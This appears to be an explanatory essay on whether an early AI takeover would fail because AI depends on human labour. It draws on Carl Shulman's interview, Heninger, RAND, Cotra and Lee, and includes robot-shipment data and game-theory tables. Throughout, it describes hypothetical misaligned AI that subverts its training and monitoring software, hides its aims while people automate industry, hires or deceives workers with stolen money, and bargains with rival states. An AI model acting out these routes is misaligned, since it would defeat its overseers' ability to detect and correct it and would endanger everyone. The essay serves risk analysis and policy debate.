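# Would an early AI takeover fail because AI depends on people? The objection and Carl Shulman's reply

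## The objection: AI cannot win without the people who keep it running

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's governments against people's will, whether or not anyone dies. Most writers who fear one are worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. A common reply, the dependence objection, is that such systems could not win any time soon because they depend on power plants, chip factories and repair work that only people can keep going. The objection concerns an early takeover, meaning one that AI attempts before robots can do this work.

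Carl Shulman answered this objection in detail in June 2023, in a two-part interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* deals mostly with how AI could speed up its own development, and the second part with how misaligned AI might take power. In outline, Shulman's answer is that an AI that still needed people could hire them, bargain with their governments or threaten them.

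In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that, depending on the day, he might put the odds of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. He counted only cases in which AI overthrows the world's governments by force or trickery, not futures in which people freely choose to share society with AI. The figure covers both early and late takeovers, so it is not an estimate of how likely an early one is to succeed. The case Shulman called central is a late one, in which AI systems that have secretly escaped their controls keep quiet while people build automated factories and armies for them.

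Other people's estimates are hard to compare with it because some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such figures wild guesses.

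### The argument, premise by premise

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until chips run calculations on it. Most of those chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which sit by the thousand in data centres that need constant electricity and cooling. Technicians replace the parts that fail, but making the replacements takes more work. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, traces the supply chain from mines that yield quartz pure enough for semiconductors, through silicon wafers and the lithography machines that etch them into chips, to the buildings that house the chips and the sources of their power. In 2023 Shulman put the number of staff designing chips at Nvidia in the low tens of thousands, and the total staff of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, at more than 70,000. Neither figure includes the companies that supply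 TSMC's machines.

The dependence objection starts from these facts. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. AI needs a physical base of chips, electricity, cooling, repair and replacement parts.
2. For now, only people can maintain and renew that base.
3. An AI with long-term goals will not destroy what it needs in order to pursue them.
4. People whose work an AI needs can refuse to do it, or can switch the AI off.
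5. So an early takeover would fail, or AI would never attempt one.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises for present systems, though people who follow robotics disagree by decades about how long the second will stay true. The problem is the last line, which treats three different conclusions as one: that AI could not kill everyone, that it could not rule, and that it could not even begin a takeover.

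The claim about killing everyone depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. If all the workers die, the power goes off and the AI stops too. That shows only that killing everyone would be fatal to the AI, so premise 3 is needed to conclude that an AI would hold back. Premise 4, about whether people would strike, is irrelevant here because they would all be dead.

Premise 3 does not support the claim that AI could not rule, because a ruler that needs power-station engineers has every reason to keep them alive and at work. The claim depends instead on a demanding version of premise 4, in which enough people refuse to work at roughly the same time, even though the AI may be paying them or threatening their families. Human governments also depend on people who could stop work tomorrow, and many unpopular ones have lasted for decades.

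An AI would, however, be more exposed than a human government. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI, unlike people, needs a constant supply of electricity, and that an AI confined to a few data centres is open to airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes and power cuts. Shulman accepted much of this. He told Patel that large server farms are easy to identify and that a very big model cannot hide on somebody's gaming computer. The leading chips of 2023 held 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model of 80 terabytes, his example, would need 500 to 1,000 of them. He thought better software could fit much of a model's ability into a smaller one, but he still expected AI to be most vulnerable in the earliest phases. Most people depend on electricity too, though some have always lived without a grid. Somebody would have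 to order a country's power to be cut, and doing so would kill patients and spoil food within days.

The claim that AI could not even begin a takeover needs premises 1, 2 and 4. It also needs a premise that is not on the list, that the AI would foresee its failure and could safely wait. Shulman gave reasons why waiting might look worse than acting. Rival AI systems might move first, developers might replace the model with a newer one, or somebody might uncover the plot. The claim also requires people to notice the takeover, since they cannot refuse to support one they have not detected. In Shulman's account, the AI first subverts the software that trains and monitors it, after which the safety reports look fine and everyone keeps supplying chips and electricity.

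### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

Jeffrey Heninger argued against the prospect of sudden extinction in an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who wrote in 2022 that people who lost a conflict with a powerful AI could expect an outcome at least as bad as everyone dropping dead within the same second. Heninger replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like the present one would probably doom itself as well.

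Heninger points to the industrial base that AI depends on. People run the power plants and make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that break. GPUs last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that makes new ones is among the most complicated ever created, with steps spread across the world and only a few key firms at each. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge that experienced engineers pass on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

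Heninger then responds to four rejoinders. One is that the AI could perhaps work out how to do everything itself. He concedes that it might, but says it could not be confident without trying, and an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, he says, since most people have capable hands and still find particular crafts hard to learn.

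Heninger accepts that the AI could practise beforehand, but he argues that people would find it much easier to spot an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than to tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals. He adds that people might foolishly ask for such a test themselves, for instance by having an AI design self-replicating probes. He also accepts that the AI might enslave or persuade skilled people until it had learned their skills, provided it could win over all of the relevant people, which he thinks is significantly harder than persuading a small and select group.

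The last rejoinder is that the AI might not care about its own survival. Heninger answers that the scenario he is criticising assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI has to survive to achieve them. His argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but there is also much less reason to expect such an AI to seek power and kill people. Some humans do commit murder-suicide, and he accepts that an AI might too, but he considers this a lesser worry.

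His reply about enslaving or persuading people concedes the most. A firm that buys chips only has to pay for them, not convince every worker in the supply chain of anything. An AI that placed ordinary orders through companies or governments it controlled would need a great many people to cooperate, but very few of them to understand and agree to what it was doing. The chip lifetimes also support both sides of the argument. If GPUs last five years or more, an AI could turn on people before it had mastered chipmaking, as long as it was fairly sure of mastering it before its chips wore out. Electricity is the tighter limit, since a grid without operators would fail far sooner than that.

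A commenter on the AI Impacts page criticized the essay more broadly. The commenter agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. The essay was little help on that question, the commenter wrote, because it does not try to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone would who had these problems and wanted to solve them. The commenter said it therefore overstates the difficulties and misses obvious partial remedies. This is a fair criticism of the essay's method, though the comment does not list the remedies.

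The copy of Heninger's argument on the forum LessWrong is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), and replies to it suggest ways an AI could avoid this. It might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware, or keep a fraction of the population at work, possibly for generations, because that would be the quickest route to independence and use the fewest resources. One reply holds that Heninger has misread the scenario, because an AI competent enough to kill everybody in an instant would already have secured its own supplies. This defends Yudkowsky's scenario by placing it later, when premise 2 is no longer true.

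In Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, a fictional AI similarly escapes its dependence on people by inventing microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power and that inventing such factories might be very hard, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. If he is right, AI would depend on people for longer than it does in the story.

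Another of the LessWrong replies describes an AI that seizes computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. It does enormous damage, then needs maintenance when nobody is left to provide it. The dependence objection is right that this AI needs people, but that need doesn't prevent the damage. Premise 3 gives a reason to expect restraint only from an AI that plans well enough to know what it needs.

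### Extinction and control

RAND, an American think tank, reached a similar view of extinction by a different method. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they defined extinction as the death of every human.

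The RAND team considered three ways an AI might try to cause human extinction. The first was nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The second was an engineered pathogen. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule this out. The third was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

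Across the scenarios the team found four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers"

If any one were missing, Vermeer writes, the attempt would fail. The last is a version of the dependence objection that does not need premise 3. In Heninger's version, the AI holds back because it values its future. In RAND's, the AI could fail even if it did not care about its future, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. By then, the report says, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". RAND's argument is therefore stronger than Heninger's wherever extinction would take months or years.

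The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, answered that RAND had asked the wrong question. It saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. More importantly, those who seize power rarely do it by killing all their subjects. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

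Shulman is right that control can come first, and RAND's findings do not address that possibility. But Rotterdam is an awkward example because the German army did not depend on Dutch engineers for its survival. It had its own soldiers, factories and food, and a Dutch general strike would not have disabled it. The case shows how little effort it can take to force a surrender with a threat. It leaves open whether a conqueror could keep control while relying on the conquered for its own survival.

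Even if AI needs people, it may not treat them well. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI and people live in symbiosis, and that it would be "mass suicide" for AI to exterminate humanity. One reader replied that people depend on animals too, and keep them as livestock.

Cotra separates extinction from rule in much the same way. In her view, AI would have to be able to keep running and multiplying without humans before it killed the last person. But she finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical jobs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is far more sceptical than she is about robots, conceded a version of this in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. He said that, given enough willing people with cameras and earpieces, an AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade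 or more before robots could replace those people affordably. He did not think people would put up with it, or at least hoped not. The dependence objection is strongest against sudden extinction, where an AI would be cutting off its own power. It is weaker against an AI that keeps people alive and at work, because it then relies on Lee's hope that they would refuse.

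## How many people AI needs, and for how long

A threat to stop work is more powerful against an AI that needs millions of people than against one that needs a few hundred, and it works only as long as the AI needs them. In January 2026 Cotra defined the point at which that need would end as the emergence of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

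Such systems would have to operate robots that repaired and eventually replaced their power lines, chips and buildings just to stay switched on. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those efficiency gains would run out. To keep multiplying, they would have to run the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to chip factories to new power stations. Over longer periods, they would also need to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

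Ability alone does not meet this definition. An AI might know how to run a power station and still lose power once the last human operator was gone, because nobody had built the robots to do the job. Cotra expects the gap between knowing how to do the work and having the machines to do it to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry. She argues that AI companies and chipmakers would automate as fast as they could to save time and money, and that an AI company with a slow supplier could take over the supplier's work.

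In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later proposed testing any industry by asking how far its output would fall if all the people were taken away. She says it would still fall by 100% in every major sector. Tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what a farmer can grow, but with nobody to operate them they would stand idle and everyone would starve. By this test, a factory can add robots for decades without coming any closer to running on its own. Cotra uses the term "adequacy" for the point when machines could first produce anything by themselves.

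### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds back today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, whereas dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers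 lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for weaker vision. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

The need for repairs may be harder to avoid. Lee described a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs mending after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he had reported on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee could not say exactly why. He estimated that even after somebody builds a humanoid that can do everything a person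 can, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan have practical knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that chip production is a bottleneck, so companies stand to profit from training AI on this knowledge. She added that future AI may be able to learn an unfamiliar job by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. The profit motive is a good argument about chip factories, but Collier pointed out that it may be weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work,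 so her forecast depends heavily on those robots arriving.

Lee expects specialised machines to remain cheaper. A robot bolted to the floor does 90% of a task, and a person brings it the parts. As the machines improve, companies automate 95% or 99% of the task and hire people for the rest. The remaining work is scattered around the world. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

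Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. An AI that relied on tens of millions of workers would need whole economies to keep functioning, and people almost anywhere could start refusing to work. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. A general strike by the rest of humanity would not stop an AI that had such a group. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far while people still have to fill gaps all over the world. Location also matters, because two thousand people spread across hundreds of mines and substations would be much harder to control than two thousand in one compound.

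### What the robot figures show

Ordinary factory automation is growing steadily. The number of industrial robots in use rose 9% in 2025, to 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At 9% a year, the number in use doubles about every eight years. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, and the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5–10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

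The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and public spaces accounted for most of the growth. Shipments in the first half of the year passed 22,000, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). More than 60% of these robots went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, or about 4,000 robots for the two combined.

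Even the totals are uncertain. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report whose figure for China alone is almost twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world over the same six months.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the evidence from 2026 favors Cotra. But Lee also wanted to know what the robots cost and how easily they could be repaired, and shipment counts don't measure either. Nor does a robot that greets visitors at a theme park reduce the number of people needed to run a power station.

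A simple calculation shows why repairs matter so much. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids a year, roughly the figure Cotra used in the debate, and that output doubles annually. After *n* doublings they make 10,000 × 2ⁿ a year, which comes to 10.24 million after ten. Over those eleven years they will have built about 20.5 million robots. The number still working depends on how long each one lasts:

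| Working life of a robot | In service after ten doublings | In service if output then stays level |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| One year | 10.2 million | 10.2 million |
| Three years | 17.9 million | 30.7 million |
| Ten years | 20.5 million | 102.4 million |

During the boom it hardly matters whether robots last three years or ten, because most of them are new, but very short lifespans would matter. Lee gave the example of a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If nobody repaired such robots, factories making ten million a year would keep only about 200,000 working at any time. Repairs would raise that number, but people or other robots would have to do them.

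By Counterpoint's count, 2026 is on course for about 50,000 humanoid robots. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 12.8 million a year in 2034, which is within Cotra's ten years. But that growth isn't guaranteed, and tens of millions of robots could replace as many people only if each robot could do a person's work.

### People as hands

Shulman argued for much faster growth on different grounds. In the first part of the interview with Patel, he assumed AI that already outperformed the best human experts and asked how quickly it could build robots using existing people and factories. Robot hands would be scarce, since the industry made only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, but people have billions of hands. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and an AI could do that part for them. Through a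 smartphone on a headset, it could watch an untrained person work and talk them through a skilled job. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could do factory work this way too.

Many of these people would work in converted car plants. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. This is correct if a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes and a robot about 90 kilograms. As a precedent, he cited American industry's switch to military production over several years during the Second World War. If the robot industry then grew to ten times the size of today's car industry, it could make 10 billion robots a year, and human labour would soon hardly matter.

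Shulman was most interested in the doubling time, which is how long a set of robots, computers and factories takes to produce another set of the same size. A company today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. For everything to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself almost at once, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman thought that mass production, better designs and eliminating most wages could cut costs by a similar factor. He concluded that robot numbers would double in less than a year, and later within months.

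Shulman's argument is about costs, and it relies on savings from a kind of AI that did not exist when he made it. It also largely leaves out delays that money cannot easily shorten, such as the time it takes to open a mine or find out why a new robot keeps breaking. Lee's experience with delivery robots is a reason to expect many such delays. But Lee was extrapolating from companies run by people, while Shulman was describing AI with the equivalent of hundreds of millions of expert engineers.

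The headsets would change how an AI depends on people before ending that dependence. At first an AI would want more human workers, because each one would speed up construction. But each worker would be easier to replace, since the AI would supply the skill. A few thousand chip engineers could do great damage today by walking out. They would have much less power if an AI had learned what they know and could guide other people through their jobs.

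### Waiting until people are no longer needed

In the route that Shulman considered central, AI hides its aims while people automate the economy for it, so it avoids a confrontation while it still needs them. He told Patel that the takeover might come only when a government gave an order to its largely automated military and nothing happened.

Patel wondered why anyone would agree to build a robot army. Shulman answered that countries distrust each other. A country a year or two ahead of its rivals can safely put off building dangerous weapons, but when the race is close, each side fears being helpless against the other. Even if governments built no robot armies, he added, AI would still operate the new factories and the robots in them.

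Depending on people gives an AI a reason to wait until machines can do the work that people do now. An AI following this route waits until then, so its dependence offers little protection.

The longer an AI waits, the more likely it is to be discovered or replaced by a newer model. It might have to hide its aims for about a decade if Cotra is right, or for as long as half a century if Lee is right, during which developers would replace their models many times. Replacement would matter less if the newer models had the same goals. Shulman thought AI systems might care little about the survival of any one copy, since training constantly creates and deletes copies. An AI would have the most reason to act early if it expected its successors to have different goals. Slow progress in robotics could therefore make an early takeover more tempting to such an AI, even though it would also make success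 less likely.

Just over 58 minutes into the second part, Patel asked whether AI's reliance on complex global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this reliance would help little in his central case, where the supply chains would be busy building everything the AI needed. He granted that it would constrain AI somewhat if AI revealed its intentions earlier, and called this "a relative weakness" early on. He saw the main benefit of such a centralised supply chain as the chance it gives governments to regulate beforehand and restrict an unsafe race. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments can control who gets them, but this works best before AI has gained influence over the people making the decisions.

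### A seed that could regrow industry

An AI might not have to automate the whole economy. Shulman also discussed a remote site with enough equipment to make more tools and eventually rebuild an industrial base. The site could be much less efficient than today's specialised supply chains, as long as it made parts faster than they wore out. He imagined very flexible machines, distantly descended from 3D printers, and compared them to digital storage that fits a library of books in a tiny space. An AI with several such sites could survive a war that destroyed everything else.

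Shulman called this "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology the seed would have to be very large, and a compact one would need things AI had not yet invented. Salvage could help until the old chips wore out, since solar panels last for decades and an empty world would have many usable chips and motors. Heninger's point about untested skills applies here too, because an AI could not be sure a seed worked until it had run for a long time without outside supplies.

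In the debate, Cotra suggested that very capable AI might never need humanoid robots. It could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and use those instead. Lee did not rule this out but thought it might take decades to develop.

### Trying to preserve the dependence

If people are safer while AI needs them, they could try to keep AI dependent on them. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that people should respond to the risk by not putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure. He preferred this to trying to prevent anyone from creating hostile AI, though he admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline.

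One reader suggested going further and banning robots with enough dexterity to repair power lines and replace servers. Another thought it would be enough to require a human operator on site, perhaps one for every ten robots, and to forbid controlling robots over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot had a wireless connection, but could more easily spot human-level dexterity. Either rule would have to be enforced worldwide, against people with a strong incentive to break it. A third reader objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would give up enormous productivity gains, and that making AI share human aims would be far cheaper if it could be done.

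*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, argues that people will hand over these systems willingly. Its example is two investment firms with equally good trading AI. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The essay predicts the same pressure to remove human checks in many other industries.

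Giving up AI then becomes harder. If a hospital uses AI to save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, switching it off means letting a hundred more people die each week. The essay also gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

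These examples are persuasive about control, and they make Lee's proposal look hard to sustain. They are less informative about maintenance, because a power company that lets AI manage its grid still needs crews to repair the lines. Once robots could do the repairs more cheaply, the company would no longer need those crews, and companies that bought the robots would gain an advantage over their competitors, as the second investment firm did.

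## Hiring people and bargaining with states

Shulman replies to the dependence objection that an AI needs only some people to work for it, and that it might win them over with money, technology or promises.

### Hiring with stolen money

An AI that had just escaped its developers' control would have a lot of skill but almost no equipment. Shulman therefore expected it to start with actions that mostly take knowledge, such as stealing money online. He gave Patel the example of North Korea, whose government raises revenue by stealing from around the world, although its hackers are far less capable than America's or China's. Patel objected that somebody has to turn up in person to open a bank account. Shulman replied that an AI could contact people electronically, including criminals, and hire them under false pretences.

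North Korea's thefts have become much larger since then. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attack took place on or about October 29, according to the FBI statement in Radcliffe (2026), *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Investigators and companies froze about $3 billion. The thieves moved funds through some 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought this was ordinary automation overseen by people, and probably not the work of an AI agent.

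The theft shows how much money hackers can steal, but a state with nearly a decade of practice carried it out. A researcher quoted by Greig says the group quickly passes its loot to Chinese money launderers, who pay a lump sum or take a percentage. An AI thief would probably need similar partners. Even if it could spend all of the roughly $3.3 billion that nobody froze, it could pay only 33,000 people $100,000 each for one year, while Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. Shulman did not claim that theft could achieve more than this, and he told Patel that tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military.

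AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) already pay people for physical work. RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people, opened in February 2026 and advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer after noticing it was running low.

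There seem to be many more willing workers than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on the site on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings had attracted almost 51,000 applications, but only 37 listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. Ninety-nine listings had come in through software connections instead of the website, which suggests that agents posted them, though people can use those connections too. By the end of May, 378 of the 779 tasks examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) involved physical action. Only 72 of the 779 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 account names.

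These numbers are tiny, and many of the listings led to no work. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, the site labelled the employer as human on all 99 listings that came in through software. This matters more for the dependence objection, because people can refuse to work for an AI only if they know they are working for one.

An AI can also manage staff for longer periods. The company Andon Labs lets AI agents run small businesses as experiments, and at its shop in San Francisco an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* (PYMNTS) reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, though the law required a human notary, and that it once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while struggling with a website's country menu. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First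 Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. A hidden AI would have no company to sign its papers, but it might need only one cooperative person to act as the legal employer of many others.

Some people might take an AI's side without pay. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users campaigned to get it back, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. But these users wanted a familiar chatbot and risked nothing by asking.

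### Whether anyone would notice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them, because it could outnumber them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed an AI as capable as a person working remotely. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running it would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could run the finished AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Its owner could instead run 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, for one year each. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

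Karnofsky conceded that people could switch off the servers. He thought the copies would therefore want an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could buy or rent it for them, so that it officially belonged to people. The copies might recruit these allies with blackmail or deception, or with a sincere promise to treat them better once AI was in charge.

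Lee answered this in a reply to readers of Understanding AI. He could not accept one step in Karnofsky's post, in which AI builds enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee concluded that anyone other than a state who tried this would "get noticed and stopped".

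One of Lee's readers suggested that an AI could use unsuspecting workers. Amazon warehouse staff pack whatever items the computer lists, so an AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere. Lee liked the example but could not see how an AI would get from there to taking over the world.

Lee's objection is persuasive against an AI that tries to hire a private army. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would not add any physical labor, and each worker the AI hired would be another person who could expose it. But a government could remove most of the obstacles on Lee's list. A state that wanted the factory would issue the permit, recruit the workers and defend the site, and the AI would not need to hide the deliveries from the government.

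### Offers to states that are behind

Shulman thought countries lagging in AI might trade a great deal for the most advanced systems. An escaped AI could copy itself out and offer its services to North Korea, Russia or China. The state would provide workers, server farms and robot factories that the AI controlled, in exchange for technology to help the state catch up. He told Patel that the AI would be selling intellectual property "maybe worth as much as the planet".

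The states with the strongest motive to accept are not always the most useful partners. North Korea could host computers, but it cannot make advanced chips, so it would have to keep acquiring them from abroad as the old ones wore out. China would be far more valuable because it has its own chip industry and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but it is much less desperate than North Korea and has more to lose.

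Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine an AI fooling a government by posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers, but he hoped even China or Russia would refuse an open bargain. Shulman said one might hope so, but gave reasons for doubt. The government would get some of the benefits immediately and could check them. If it refused, the leading powers would keep moving ahead, or some other country might take the deal. The AI could also argue that it had never agreed to obey the governments in power when it was created, and that it had no wish to harm people. It might negotiate better than any human politician and know the other side's secrets. Shulman did not think persuasion was all-powerful, and said people resist it a good deal.

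An example with invented numbers makes the argument about rivals precise. Two states each receive an offer from the AI. If both refuse, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one accepts, it gains an advantage and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both accept, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. Whatever the other state does, accepting gives a state the higher payoff (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore accept, although each would have been better off if both had refused.

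Now suppose that any acceptance, by one state or both, brings a probability *p* of an AI takeover that is worth 0 to everyone. A state that accepts alone can then expect 4(1 − *p*). This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual refusal whenever *p* is greater than 1/4. With a 40% risk, the payoffs become:

| What the states do | No risk of takeover | 40% risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 3 each | 3 each |
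| Only one accepts | 4 for that state, 1 for the other | 2.4 for that state, 0.6 for the other |
| Both accept | 2 each | 1.2 each |

At this level of risk, a state doesn't gain by accepting if it expects the other to refuse. If it expects the other to accept, it does better by accepting too, because the danger exists either way and 1.2 is more than 0.6. Mutual refusal and mutual acceptance are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. A state would do better by refusing after its rival had accepted only if a second acceptance added enough danger. If one acceptance carried a 30% risk, the risk from two would have to exceed 65%.

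An AI that wanted a deal with governments would try to convince each one that the risk was low and that its rival was about to accept. Governments could protect themselves by warning each other about such offers and letting each other inspect their data centres. But if they distrusted each other enough to find an offer tempting, these arrangements would be hard to set up.

### Whether an AI's promises are believable

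A government can test new technology when it arrives, but not an AI's promise to treat it well after winning. Shulman admitted that people would struggle to tell whether such a promise was true. He also told Patel that it was "not totally unbelievable", because keeping it would take only a small part of the AI's resources. An AI that controlled the world's industry could make its allies rich with a tiny share of the output. But being able to share the wealth would not give the AI a reason to do it, and by then nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

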